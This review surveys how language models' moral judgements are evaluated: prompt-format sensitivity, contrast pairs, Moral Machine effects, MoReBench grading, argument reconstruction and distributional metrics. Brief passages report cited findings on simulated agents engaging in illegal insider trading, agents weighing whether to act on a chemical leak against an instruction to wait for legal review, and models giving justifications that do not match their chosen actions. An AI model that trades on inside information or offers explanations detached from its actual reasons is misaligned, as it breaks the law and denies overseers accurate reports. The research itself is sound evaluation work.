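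The free-text answers were far more lenient about whether the narrator was to blame. Of the verdicts that flipped on this question, 775 cleared the narrator and 100 shifted to blaming the narrator. Random misreading would not produce such a lopsided result. People who ask a chatbot about a quarrel rarely supply a list of permitted verdicts, so an ethics evaluation with fixed options may make a model look stricter than it is in ordinary use.

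Longer reasoning before the answer did not make verdicts much more stable. Four reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps first, had an overall flip rate of 19.4% on a larger sample of 1,200 original and rewritten posts. Two of them could be compared with close counterparts that lacked the extra reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three structured prompts on 69.2% of the posts with extended thinking and 67.8% without it. For DeepSeek, the figures were 61.3% with the extra reasoning and 58.6% without it. The written reasoning contained more reconsideration on the posts with the least stable verdicts, probably because those posts were harder.

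### Sixteen ways to ask about a runaway car

Oh and Demberg tested whether prompt format changes models' answers to dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about a self-driving car whose brakes fail. The model chooses who dies, for instance three elderly pedestrians or three younger passengers. The study used eight prompt templates, each with two styles of option label. Some templates swapped the options or their labels, while others changed punctuation, asked which case was better "for you", or told the model never to start its response with "I". This part of the study tested four open models from 2023 and 2024.

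The most consistent of the four models, LLaMa3.1-70B-Instruct, made the same choice in all sixteen formats in only 12.6% of cases. LLaMa3-8B did so in 1.3% of cases, and the other two in almost none. This measure is very demanding. Even a model unaffected by format would answer all sixteen prompts alike in only 19% of cases if it gave its usual answer to each case 90% of the time. Adding more formats would lower that figure.

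Oh and Demberg did not rerun the original prompt, so they did not measure how often choices flip by chance. For the 70B model, two kinds of separator, a question mark and the ban on "I" each flipped between 10.9% and 11.7% of choices. Such similar rates from four unrelated, trivial changes suggest that most of these flips were sampling noise. Exchanging the contents of the two options flipped 19.3% of choices, and exchanging their labels flipped 36.7%, so these two changes very probably had a real effect.

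A control experiment showed that the larger models could do the task. When one option killed the pedestrians and the other killed nobody, the 70B model chose correctly 99.4% of the time on average with the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2". But it chose correctly in all sixteen formats on only 64.5% of these easy cases, mostly because it made errors when option (B) came before option (A). An evaluation that used only the standard prompt would have reported 99.7% accuracy.

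The format can even make a model appear to have moral values. In Kazuhiro Takemoto's earlier study of the same dilemmas, the option that saved more people was "Case 1" about three times out of four, so a model that habitually picked "Case 1" would seem to care about saving lives. Oh and Demberg therefore recommend balancing the order of the options, as psychologists do with human participants, and reporting results for several prompts.

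### The same moral features in a different list

Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) reach a more optimistic conclusion in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. Their benchmark, MORPH-1K, has 1,000 short cases, written by GPT-5.4, about matters such as harm, fairness and loyalty in private, professional and public life. They asked eight models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to list every morally relevant feature of each case. They then asked again with one of five kinds of distraction added: an unrelated anecdote (negative, neutral or positive in mood), irrelevant details, or an old chat about something else.

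The distractions changed the number of features on the lists. The change was statistically significant for 34 of the 40 combinations of model and distraction, although with 1,000 cases even a tiny change can be significant, and the paper does not give its size. To find out whether the content had changed too, Kilov and colleagues used an embedding model, which turns a piece of text into a long list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. For two vectors a and b,

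cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and lower the more they diverge. For each feature on one list, they found the most similar feature on the other, and then averaged the results.

Similarity between the original and distracted lists averaged 0.80 to 0.86, depending on the model. For comparison, Kilov and colleagues also paired lists from unrelated cases, which scored 0.57 to 0.69. Every model's similarity score exceeded its own threshold by about 0.16 or more under every distraction. The researchers infer that distractions change the format and level of detail of the answers but leave the moral content mostly intact.

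Embedding similarity can detect a complete breakdown, but the loss of one important feature is harder to detect. Kilov and colleagues tested the measure on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small and much older model, which scored at or below the threshold with several distractions. But suppose a model lists ten features, and nine of them reappear with a similarity of 0.87. The missing feature is that the owner had agreed, which decides the case. If its closest remaining match scores 0.61, the average falls only from 0.87 to 0.84, and the scores of individual cases already vary by about that much.

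The threshold is also easy to pass. Two lists about the same family quarrel will resemble each other more than either resembles a list about a chemical plant, even if they disagree about what matters. A useful second reference point would be the similarity between two lists that a model writes for the same undistracted case. If that were 0.86, the distractions would have had almost no effect on the best models, whereas 0.95 would mean the distractions had changed their lists a fair amount. Kilov and colleagues don't report this figure, and they combined three answers into each list, which hides variation from run to run. They acknowledge that the measure may be too coarse and that a model giving the same generic answer to every case would appear perfectly stable.

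### Why both results can hold

A change in wording can reverse a model's verdict even when the model identifies the same moral considerations. Suppose a model gives the considerations against a person's conduct a total weight of 49 and those in its favour a total of 51. If a new phrase shifts two points from the second group to the first, the model will list the same considerations but reach the opposite verdict. An invariance test that compares verdicts detects this change but overstates its importance in close cases, while a test that compares only the considerations can miss it.

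The studies also differ in what they changed. Models were fairly robust to changes in trivial details, which both studies tested. The large flip rates in the Reddit study came from new instructions and retellings, which MORPH-1K does not test. MORPH-1K's distractions may have been easy to ignore, because the anecdotes came before a question about "the following story". Its cases were also clear examples of particular moral concerns, while the Reddit posts included many on which the models' verdicts wavered even before any changes.

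The models in MORPH-1K were also about a year newer and used a high reasoning setting, but recent models can still be very sensitive to wording. In 2026, Libert and colleagues tested nine leading models as agents that had to act or hold back in three simulated jobs. In one, an agent monitoring a factory detects a chemical leak but has been instructed to wait for legal review. Paraphrasing a scenario while keeping the facts and numbers the same changed how often a model acted by up to 99 percentage points. That is the most extreme result from many comparisons, and they deliberately wrote dilemmas in which both choices are defensible. Still, they ran each wording 100 times, so sampling noise can't explain a gap that large.

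A researcher could measure how often the same features lead to different verdicts by asking one set of models to identify the features and give a verdict on both the original and perturbed versions of each case.

### When the wording carries moral information

One objection to invariance tests is that the changes may be morally relevant. A first-person story is one party's account of a quarrel, so a reasonable listener allows for bias and trusts the same story more from a neutral narrator. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva concede that a retelling can alter how deliberate an act seems or how close the people seem, and that both may matter morally. The objection applies even more to their persuasion cues, because a line like "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" is evidence about the narrator.

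Some supposedly trivial edits have the same problem. One surface edit removed the narrator's height, age and weight from a post about body image, and at least three of the four models changed their verdict. In a sample case from MORPH-1K, Anika wants to hire an agency to look after elderly relatives, and the version with "irrelevant" details mentions that she is a nurse. Some readers would think her training affects what she owes her family. Two experts reviewed 30 such cases for Kilov and colleagues and almost always agreed that the additions were irrelevant, so the problem may be rare.

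The objection is strong against the 24.3% for point of view, but it does not apply to changes outside the story. Moving the instructions from before the post to the system prompt, or replacing "Case 1" with "(A)", gives the model no information about who behaved badly. Asking for an explanation first might lead to a more careful verdict, but that would mean the usual verdict was careless.

For changes within the story, researchers could show the two versions to separate groups of people. If the people's verdicts shift as much as the model's do, the model may be responding to something real. If only the model's verdicts shift, the objection is much weaker. Researchers could also fix the moral theory in advance. *Incoherent by Design* (2026) told models which ethical framework to apply, varied the scenarios slightly, and still found significant inconsistency in several leading models. Fixing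 the framework leaves less room to dispute which details are relevant. A strict utilitarian, for example, has no reason to care who tells the story if the consequences are known to be the same.

### Consistent and wrong

The other objection is that consistency proves very little. A model that answers "wrong" to every case has a flip rate of zero, and so would one that always saved men over women in the runaway-car dilemmas. LLaMa3.1-70B was least stable when the two groups differed only in gender, where inconsistency is arguably better than a firm preference.

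A model can also be consistent because it relies on a shortcut, such as an option's label or position. When Oh and Demberg swapped the labels of the two options in the runaway-car dilemmas, Mistral-7B changed only 10% of its choices. When they swapped the contents, it changed 78%. They attribute this to a preference for one label, but a preference for one position fits better, because the model mostly kept its choice when only the labels moved. Under either explanation, the content of the dilemmas had little influence on its choices.

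An invariance test can expose a shortcut only if it changes the cue the model uses. Of the two invented models from earlier, model P judges by whether the owner consented and model Q by whether the verb is harsh. Renaming the characters changes neither model's verdicts. Replacing every harsh verb with a mild one, and vice versa, leaves P's verdicts the same but flips all of Q's, and Q's accuracy falls from 80% to 20%. Evaluators therefore need to guess which cues a model is likely to use and change those. A general instruction to paraphrase may not change the tone of the verbs.

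This makes the evidence one-sided. A flip rate well above the noise floor, after a change that really is irrelevant, shows that something other than the morally relevant facts influenced the verdicts, while a low flip rate shows only that the model ignored the features the researcher happened to change. Evaluators can use the same data to report the share of cases the model gets right in every version. Both inconsistent models and consistently wrong ones score low on this measure. Q would still score well if no version changed the verbs, which is one reason to also test whether verdicts change when a relevant fact does.

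Perfect stability can be hard to interpret even when the behaviour is good. Libert and colleagues found that paraphrasing a scenario could change an AI agent's likelihood of illegal insider trading by up to 88.7 percentage points. A model that never engaged in insider trading under any wording might have a firm disposition against it. The model might also have recognised the scenario from its training data, in which case it might not behave as well in similar situations that were new to it.

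## Does the verdict change when the morally relevant facts change?

A contrast pair is two cases that differ only in one morally relevant fact and should get different verdicts. For example, Nina borrows her neighbour's car in both cases, but in the first he has told her not to and in the second he has told her she may. A model that judges by consent will call only the first act wrong.

Evaluators need contrast pairs as well as invariance tests, because a model can do well on either alone without any moral competence. A model that answers "wrong" to everything passes every invariance test, and one that reacts to any change in wording will often pass contrast pairs.

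### Contrast pairs and group scores

The method comes from research on language understanding. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) warn about test sets with gaps that let simple rules succeed. In one well-known test, a model has to say whether one sentence follows from another. The words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appeared in examples where the answer was yes, so a model could take them as a sign that the answer was no.

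Gardner and colleagues had experts edit existing test cases by hand, as lightly as possible, so that the correct answer changed. An edited case keeps most of the original's shortcut cues, so a model that relies on those cues will tend to repeat its old answer. The experts edited cases from ten datasets, none of them about ethics, and the models of the time scored up to 25% lower on the edited cases. For many of the datasets, producing roughly 1,000 cases took only about a week of one person's time.

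They also proposed a stricter way of scoring. A model gets credit for a set of related cases only if it gets every case in the set right. Three of the five ETHICS tasks use group scoring of this kind. If a model gets each case right with probability p, and its errors are independent, then for groups of k cases

group score = pᵏ

so 80% accuracy becomes 0.8⁴ = 41% on groups of four. Someone who guesses between two answers gets a whole group of four right one time in sixteen.

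Group scoring separates the two invented models that each scored 80% on 400 cases of taking. Suppose a researcher pairs every case with one that has the same verb but reverses the owner's consent. Model Q bases its verdicts on the verb, so it gives both cases the same verdict and gets exactly one right. It scores 50% on the cases and 0% on the pairs. Model P bases its verdicts on consent but misreads a fifth of the cases. It still scores 80% on the cases, and 64% on the pairs if its misreadings are independent.

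Errors are often not independent, and then accuracy alone doesn't determine the group score. With 100 groups of four and 80 errors in total, the possible results vary widely:

| How the 80 errors fall | Groups with all four cases right |
|---|---|
| No group has more than one error | 20% |
| Errors are independent | about 41% |
| Errors cluster, with an intra-cluster correlation of 0.5 | about 64% |
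| Every group is either all right or all wrong | 80% |

The third figure assumes a beta-binomial distribution, a common model for clustered results.

A group score can look alarmingly low simply because every answer in a group must be correct. It also exaggerates progress. If accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, the score for groups of four independent cases rises from 41% to 66%. The group score is also less precise, because 400 cases make only 100 groups. The 95% interval is about ±9.6 points around a group score of 41%, compared with ±3.9 around an accuracy of 80%. Reports should therefore give both scores and the group size. The published ETHICS averages mix the two kinds of score.

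Gardner and colleagues warn that contrast sets have only negative predictive power. They can show that a model gets the task wrong but not that it gets the task right, because nobody can write every case close to the original. A model that answers "not wrong" whenever the owner says something like "you may" would pass the pair about Nina's car, but it would also excuse a thief who forced the owner to say those words at knifepoint. Pairs are more informative if they express the same fact in several ways and some cases include a fact that cancels it.

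Contrast pairs also need two labels that people agree on. Agreement is easy to get in a case about a borrowed car but hard in a real dilemma, where one extra fact may shift people's opinions without settling the question.

### Measuring the effect of each fact

Researchers don't need labels if they build cases from a template and choose each fact at random. They can then compare the verdicts with and without a given fact. Random choice balances the other facts on average, so any remaining difference is due to that fact.

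The best-known example is the Moral Machine, the source of the runaway-car dilemmas. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, collected 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. The measure that researchers use with these dilemmas is the average marginal component effect, or AMCE, which comes from a survey method called conjoint analysis. For a fact that can be present or absent,

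AMCE = average of [P(verdict with the fact) − P(verdict without it)]

where the average runs over all the combinations of the other facts. If the facts are independent of one another, the estimate is a simple subtraction. Suppose a model saves the younger group in 70% of the cases where age differs and the older group in 30%. The effect of being young is then 40 percentage points.

The invented test of 400 cases, where harsh verbs went with wrongdoing 80% of the time, shows why randomising matters. The table compares it with a new test of 400 cases in which consent and verb vary independently. Each figure is the number of percentage points by which a feature changes the share of "wrong" verdicts.

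| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| No consent, original cases | +60 | +60 |
| Harsh verb, original cases | +36 | +100 |
| No consent, randomised cases | +60 | 0 |
| Harsh verb, randomised cases | 0 | +100 |

The original cases wrongly suggest that the two models respond equally to consent and that P responds to the verb. Neither pattern appears in the randomised cases. The 95% interval around P's 60-point effect in those cases is about ±8 points, so 400 cases are plenty for an effect of this size. The same cases also show the effect of every other fact in the template, whereas each contrast pair tests only one.

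An average can hide how facts interact. Suppose consent lowers the share of "wrong" verdicts by 90 points when the owner is an adult and by 10 when the owner is a five-year-old. If the cases are split evenly between the two, the AMCE is 50 points. A model whose verdicts shift by 50 points whether the adult or the child consents has the same AMCE but worse judgement. Evaluators can calculate the effects separately for adults and children, although each estimate then rests on fewer cases.

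The design of the dilemmas also influences the effects. The Moral Machine results seemed to show that people want cars to spare women, the young and the rich at the expense of men, the old and the poor. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) ran several studies with a revised design and concluded that the apparent preference for inequality came from the original trolley-type set-up. Randomisation can establish that a fact changed the answers in a particular task, but not that the same fact would change people's or models' answers in a different task.

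### Seventy-five language models and a runaway car

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) applied the method to 75 model configurations, nearly all released in 2024 or 2025. Each standard model judged 10,000 dilemmas, and each model with extended reasoning judged 5,000. The dilemmas varied nine factors: age, gender, social status, fitness, species, number of characters, whether the characters were crossing legally, whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether saving them required the car to swerve.

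Each model therefore has nine effects, and so does the average of the human participants. Takemoto measured the distance between the two sets of numbers:

D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

where m₁ … m₉ are the model's effects and h₁ … h₉ the human ones. Larger models were closer to people. A model with ten times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, had on average a distance about 21% smaller. Size explained about half of the variation. Models with extended reasoning were also closer, particularly the small ones.

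Takemoto treats a smaller distance as better alignment with human preferences, mostly those of participants in Western countries. A smaller distance is weaker evidence of moral competence, because if people in the experiment favoured the rich, a model that ignores wealth will be further from them than one that shares the bias. Two models can also be equally far from people for different reasons, one because it gives too little weight to the number of lives and the other because it gives too much weight to fitness. Readers can see which facts each model responds to from the nine separate effects, which Takemoto has published, but not from the distance.

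Even a single effect may have a cause unrelated to moral judgment. Because of the imbalance in Takemoto's earlier study, a model that always picked "Case 1" would have appeared to favor saving the larger group, with an effect of about 50 points. The 2026 study takes its prompts and its method of generating scenarios from the earlier study, so it may have the same imbalance.

### Finding the relevant facts in a long story

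Snoswell and colleagues object that whoever writes a case has already picked out the relevant facts. This objection applies to both contrast pairs and randomised dilemmas. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can find the relevant facts themselves. Some of the same researchers later built the MORPH-1K benchmark.

People and six models from 2024 and early 2025 completed the same five tasks: identify the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, say why each one matters, reach an overall judgement, and say what further information would help. The first experiment used 12 short vignettes from published datasets. The second used 12 unpublished stories that contained no morally loaded words and mixed the relevant features with irrelevant details. The second experiment also included answers from professional philosophers.

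Almost 600 members of the public judged each experiment. They saw two answers to a case at a time and picked the better one for each task. Kilov and colleagues then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a skill score β such that

P(system i beats system j) = 1 / (1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ))

The table converts scores for identifying relevant features into win rates against lay people, whose score is set to zero. For example, a model with β = 0.33 would win 58% of its comparisons with them. A dash means the difference from lay people was not statistically significant.

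| | Wins against lay people, published vignettes | Wins against lay people, new stories with irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | – |
| o1 | 56% | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – |
| Philosophers | not included | – |

On the published vignettes, no model did significantly worse than lay people on any of the five tasks. On the new stories, three models did worse than lay people at identifying the relevant features, and two of those also did worse at weighing them. No model differed significantly from lay people at explaining why features matter or at reaching a conclusion.

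Kilov and colleagues conclude that tidy vignettes make models look better than they are. The results support this, but they don't show which change was responsible. The new stories were more cluttered, but they were also less familiar and lacked verbs such as "steal" that signal a moral problem. The models may have done well on the published vignettes partly because those were in their training data. A researcher could separate these explanations by writing new stories and presenting each one with and without the clutter.

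For each vignette, Kilov and colleagues picked the best human answer but used the first answer that each model gave, so the human side of the comparison was stronger than a typical person. An ordinary person might have lost to the models in the second experiment as well. The selection of answers doesn't explain why the models' results got worse, because it was done the same way in both experiments.

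The judges' ability to recognise good moral reasoning is also uncertain. On average, 72% to 73% of the judges in each comparison sided with the majority. With 8 to 12 judges per comparison, random votes would have produced about 61% to 64%, so the judges agreed only modestly more than chance. They rated the philosophers no higher than lay people. Philosophers may be no better at this task, or the public may not notice when they are.

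Contrast pairs could test the same skill without judges. A researcher could state in the middle of a two-page story that the neighbour had agreed, reverse that fact in a second version, and check whether the model's verdict changes. If the verdict changes when the story is two sentences long but not when it is two pages long, the model can use the fact but fails to find it in the longer text.

### Grading a model's reasoning

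Writing contrast pairs takes much more work than reading a model's explanations. If explanations reliably gave the underlying reasons for verdicts, evaluators could grade the explanations instead.

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of this kind, with 1,000 dilemmas and 23,018 criteria for judging how a model reasons about them. In some dilemmas the model advises a person, for instance on whether to eat an unappetising meal a friend has cooked. In others the model makes the decision itself, for instance as a research agent that could bend the reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. The criteria came from 53 experts in moral philosophy, who weighted each one from −3 for a critical fault to +3 for a critical strength. Another language model decides whether an answer meets each criterion.

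Chiu and colleagues applied half of the dilemmas to the thinking traces of 14 reasoning models from 2025. A thinking trace is the text that such a model writes before its final answer. The models met these shares of the criteria on average:

| What the criteria cover | Share met |
|---|---|
| Avoiding illegal or harmful advice | 81.1% |
| Setting out the reasoning clearly | 53.6% |
| Identifying the relevant considerations | 52.7% |
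| Helping the person to act | 50.1% |
| Weighing the considerations against one another logically | 47.9% |

The contrast between the first and last rows is partly due to the criteria themselves. A trace can avoid harmful advice by leaving things out, but it has to contain an argument to meet a criterion about logic. Companies that keep their models closed tend to publish only a summary of the trace, and those models averaged 42% on logic, compared with 55% for open models with full traces. Smaller models often outscored larger ones from the same family, and Chiu and colleagues suspect that the smaller models write out more of their steps. A low logic score may therefore reflect reasoning that the model did but the published trace left out.

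Chiu and colleagues also checked that the criteria don't favour one side. Experts wrote high-quality analyses of 30 dilemmas, and other experts wrote equally careful ones that argued for the opposite conclusion. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference well within the noise. This neutrality is good in a test of reasoning about dilemmas, but a score that stays the same when the conclusion is reversed can't show that the reasoning led to the conclusion. The experts' analyses also scored far below the maximum of 1, so a middling score from a model need not mean poor reasoning.

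### A more favourable reading

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that MoReBench underrates the models. Lazar also co-authored *Discerning What Matters*, whose results were less favorable to models. Zhu and Lazar point out that the philosophers wrote lists of criteria while the models wrote essays, and an essay that mentioned every possible consideration would be a bad one. So they asked models to write lists of criteria for 100 of the dilemmas and checked how many of the philosophers' points appeared in them.

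Three leading models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6) captured 83.6% to 89.0% of the philosophers' points by weight. Their essays on the same cases had scored 68% to 72%. Four small, older models captured 81% to 86%, though their essays had scored only 54% to 58%.

Capture doesn't penalise superfluous considerations, so a model that listed every consideration it could think of would score very well. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, captured more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. This seems more likely to be because long lists of standard considerations match many criteria than because Mistral understands the dilemmas better. A useful control would be to score each list against the criteria for an unrelated dilemma. If the lists still captured 60%, much of the 89% would come from generic considerations.

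Zhu and Lazar also found that many of the philosophers' criteria were unusually hard to meet. Under MoReBench's instructions, a criterion should reflect what most good answers would include. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 criteria for the public dilemmas against this rule, and 44% had new wording after a review by Gemini 3.1 Pro. With these changes, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

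How much this vindicates the models depends on what the new wording removed. Some of the original criteria combined several demands or required a point to be made in a particular way. When Zhu and Lazar compared philosophers' and models' criteria that made nearly the same point, answers met the models' versions 4 to 6 percentage points more often, which is a fair estimate of the effect of awkward wording. But scores on the unchanged criteria barely moved, so scores on the rewritten ones must have risen by around 40 points, probably mostly because the new versions required less.

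MoReBench's instructions also include an opposing requirement, that criteria be specific to the dilemma. Specific criteria can miss a good answer that takes a different approach, while general ones can reward an answer that would fit any dilemma. After the rewrite, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2, so the easier test hardly distinguishes between them.

Zhu and Lazar's reply weakens the claim that models don't know which considerations matter. But they write that their results don't settle whether models' judgements arise for the right sort of reasons, and that a model may write good criteria but fail in a messier setting where it has to notice what matters.

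### Scores that depend on the answer format

Even a test of pure argument can measure something else. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, took arguments from three articles in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A model saw the premises and had to supply the conclusion, or saw the conclusion and had to supply the premises. Another model compared its answers with the reference version and calculated an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's claims that are correct) with recall (the share of the correct claims that it found):

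F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51. Kierans and colleagues then read one model's reasoning to find out why the scores were so low. Models often listed several conclusions when the reference had only one. If a model lists four conclusions and one is correct, recall is 1 but precision is 0.25, so F1 is 0.4. Models also split a compound claim into two correct halves, and the grader gave no credit for either.

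Next, Kierans and colleagues tried other instructions on five leading models, a different set from the original twelve. Telling Claude Opus 4.5 how many premises to find raised its score on those questions from 0.51 to 0.66. With the best combination of format and instructions for each model, all five scored between 0.65 and 0.68. Those combinations were chosen after seeing the results, so this range is a best case that includes some luck. When all five models used the same improved format, their average rose from 0.51 to 0.58, which is a better estimate of how much the original format had lowered their scores.

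Removing the encyclopedia passage made little difference, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better without it. The arguments are famous enough for the models to know them already, so a good score may reflect memory as much as reasoning. Nobody has measured how well people do. The grader agreed only moderately with the human rater (kappa of about 0.52).

Kierans and colleagues' scoring penalizes long lists, whereas Zhu and Lazar's rewards them, so a model that habitually lists everything will look weak on the first test and strong on the second. Stated reasoning, like a verdict, therefore needs testing in more than one format before anyone draws conclusions from it.

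### Reasons before and after the verdict

A model can identify all the right considerations and still reach its verdict without relying on them. One clue is whether its reasons differ when it gives them after the verdict instead of before. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, gave 640 dilemmas about a runaway car to a range of models from 2025 and earlier. The models reasoned before deciding in one condition and explained their decisions afterward in the other.

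Another model sorted the reasons into 16 types. Eight were consequentialist, such as maximising the number of lives saved, and eight were deontological, such as treating everyone equally. Samway and colleagues subtracted the deontological share of the reasons from the consequentialist share. They also measured how often a model saved the larger group when the groups differed in size, on a scale from 0 (never) to 1 (always).

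| | Reasons before the verdict | Reasons after the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist share minus deontological share | 0.052 | 0.230 |
| Tendency to save the larger group | 0.792 | 0.641 |

About 53% of the reasons given before a verdict were consequentialist, compared with about 62% of those given after one. The paper's abstract describes reasoning before the verdict as favouring deontology, but the average of 0.052 is close to an even split and leans slightly towards consequentialism.

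As the second row shows, models saved the larger group less often when they decided first, yet they talked more about consequences afterwards. Samway and colleagues suggest that these verdicts came from associations learned in training, such as those with particular kinds of people, and that the models then constructed a consequentialist justification. That would fit the numbers, but so might another explanation. A model that saves one doctor instead of five criminals has a different decision to explain than one that saves the five, and it may cite the doctor's future contribution because that is the best available argument. Comparing only the dilemmas on which a model reached the same verdict in both orders would show how much of the shift comes from the order alone.

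Reasons written before the verdict also correlated more strongly with the choices than reasons written after it. For example, models that mentioned the number of lives more often saved the larger group more often. Samway and colleagues take this to suggest that reasoning before a verdict is more faithful than an explanation after it, but they note that a correlation across models can't establish a cause. They also cite earlier evidence that models don't always base their answers on the reasoning they write.

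Polished moral language is not much help either. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) reports that 13 models overwhelmingly used the language of the two highest stages on a scale of moral development, regardless of model size or prompt. Some models gave justifications that did not match the actions they chose. If nearly every model uses the language of mature moral reasoning, that language is no evidence of how a particular model decides.

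### How much stated reasons reveal

A good explanation shows that a model can name a consideration when asked, but it is much weaker evidence that the consideration decided the verdict. Explanations are still worth checking, because a model that never mentions consent, however the evaluator asks, probably gives it little weight in its advice.

Explanations written after a verdict can't have influenced it, although they may still correctly describe what did. Reasoning written beforehand could have, because the model produces its verdict with that text in its context. Samway and colleagues' results show that reasoning first changes what models choose, but not that the particular reasons in the text caused the change.

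Contrast pairs can test whether a model's explanations match the reasons behind its verdicts. Suppose a model judges 200 cases in which someone takes something without consent. In 100 it names the lack of consent as decisive, and in the other 100 it gives only other reasons. A researcher adds consent to all 200 cases and runs them again. If 70 verdicts change in the first group and 20 in the second, the explanations are a useful guide to the model's underlying reasons. If 45 change in each group, consent affects the verdicts, but the explanations don't show when. Rerunning the unaltered cases would show how many of the changes are noise.

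Snoswell and colleagues' survey found no test of this kind. Even without one, an evaluator can use a model's stated reasons as suggestions for which facts to vary. If a model says it excused Nina because her neighbour had agreed to lend the car, the evaluator can change the case so that he had not agreed and ask again.

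## Does the model's spread of answers match the spread of human judgements?

Suppose 100 people judge two cases. In the first, 99 call the act wrong, and in the second, 55 do. The majority label is "wrong" both times, so a model that answers "not wrong" loses one point on each case, even though 45 of the 100 people agree with it on the second. The human judgement distribution preserves the difference between the cases because it records the proportion of people who gave each answer.

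ETHICS leaves out cases that divide people, but these may be common. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) examined international survey questions and found that no answer had more than 60% support in 56.8% of question-country pairs. This figure is only a rough guide for ethics tests, because many of the questions have nothing to do with morality and some offer more than two answers, which makes 60% harder to reach.

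### Three measures of distance

Suppose people split 55–45 between verdicts A and B. Model R always answers A, and model S answers A 60% of the time. An evaluator who takes each model's most frequent answer will mark both as correct.

Write hⱼ for the share of people who choose verdict j and mⱼ for the share of the model's answers. The total variation distance is half the sum of the differences:

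TV = ½ Σ |hⱼ − mⱼ|

With two verdicts, this is the gap between the model's share of A answers and the human share, which is 0.45 for model R and 0.05 for model S. It is also the share of a model's answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, aⱼ = (hⱼ + mⱼ)/2:

JSD = ½ Σ hⱼ log₂(hⱼ/aⱼ) + ½ Σ mⱼ log₂(mⱼ/aⱼ)

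The Jensen–Shannon divergence, calculated with base-2 logarithms, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no verdict in common. Some researchers report its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance, and some use natural logarithms, so readers need to know which version was used before they compare figures.

Cross-entropy measures how badly the model's probabilities predict the verdicts of individual people:

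cross-entropy = −Σ hⱼ ln mⱼ

| | TV | JSD | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model R (always A) | 0.45 | 0.27 | infinite |
| Model S (A 60% of the time) | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.693 |
| A model that matches people exactly | 0 | 0 | 0.688 |

Model R's cross-entropy is infinite because it assigns no probability to a verdict that 45% of people choose. The lowest possible cross-entropy is above zero whenever people disagree, and it rises as they become more divided, so a figure of 0.69 is hard to interpret without the minimum for the same cases.

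Model R has the higher expected accuracy. If the evaluator runs each case once, S will get this one wrong 40% of the time and R never will. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) makes the general point with a biased coin. Always guessing the likelier side gives the most correct guesses on average, and guessing in proportion to the coin's bias gives fewer. Training a model to give the best answer therefore tends to move its spread of answers away from the spread of human judgements.

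### Three ways to obtain the model's distribution

Evaluators can get the mⱼ in three ways:

- They can read the token probabilities, the chances the model assigns to each possible next piece of text, such as "A" or "B".
- They can run the case many times and count the verdicts.
- They can ask the model to estimate what percentage of people would choose each verdict.

The first two methods agree, apart from sampling noise, when the model answers in one word at a temperature of 1, which leaves its probabilities unadjusted. They can differ when the model reasons first, because the token probabilities then depend on the reasoning already written, and each new run may reason differently.

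The third method can give a very different result. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) asked five models to reproduce the survey answers and book preferences of groups such as Democrats or women. They also tried a variant of sampling in which the model writes 30 answers in a row. The table gives the average total variation distance for GPT-4, now an old model, and for two simple baselines.

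| | Distance from the group's answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, stated percentages | 0.229 |
| GPT-4, 30 answers in one reply | 0.278 |
| Equal shares for every answer | 0.363 |
| GPT-4, token probabilities | 0.550 |
| Everything on the group's most popular answer | 0.712 |

GPT-4's token probabilities matched the human answers less closely than an even split across the options would have, but the percentages it stated were fairly good. Lack of knowledge can't explain the gap, because the token probabilities were also far off in another test, where Meister and colleagues told models the exact bias of a coin and asked them to simulate a flip. The stated percentages and the written sequences of flips came much closer.

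Wagner and Abend explain why. A language model first learns to continue text the way people write it. Companies then train it to give the response that earns the highest reward, and each reward is for a single response rather than a spread of them. When the model is asked for a verdict, that response is the best verdict, but when it is asked for percentages, the response is the percentages themselves.

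Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) found evidence of this effect in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* by comparing models' answers to survey questions before and after the later stages of training. The Jensen–Shannon distance between the models' answers and those of US respondents rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B. Newer training methods may add to the problem. According to *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025), models that had learned to reason on tasks with checkable answers predicted the spread of human labels worse than models trained on human preferences, at least on the items that divided people most.

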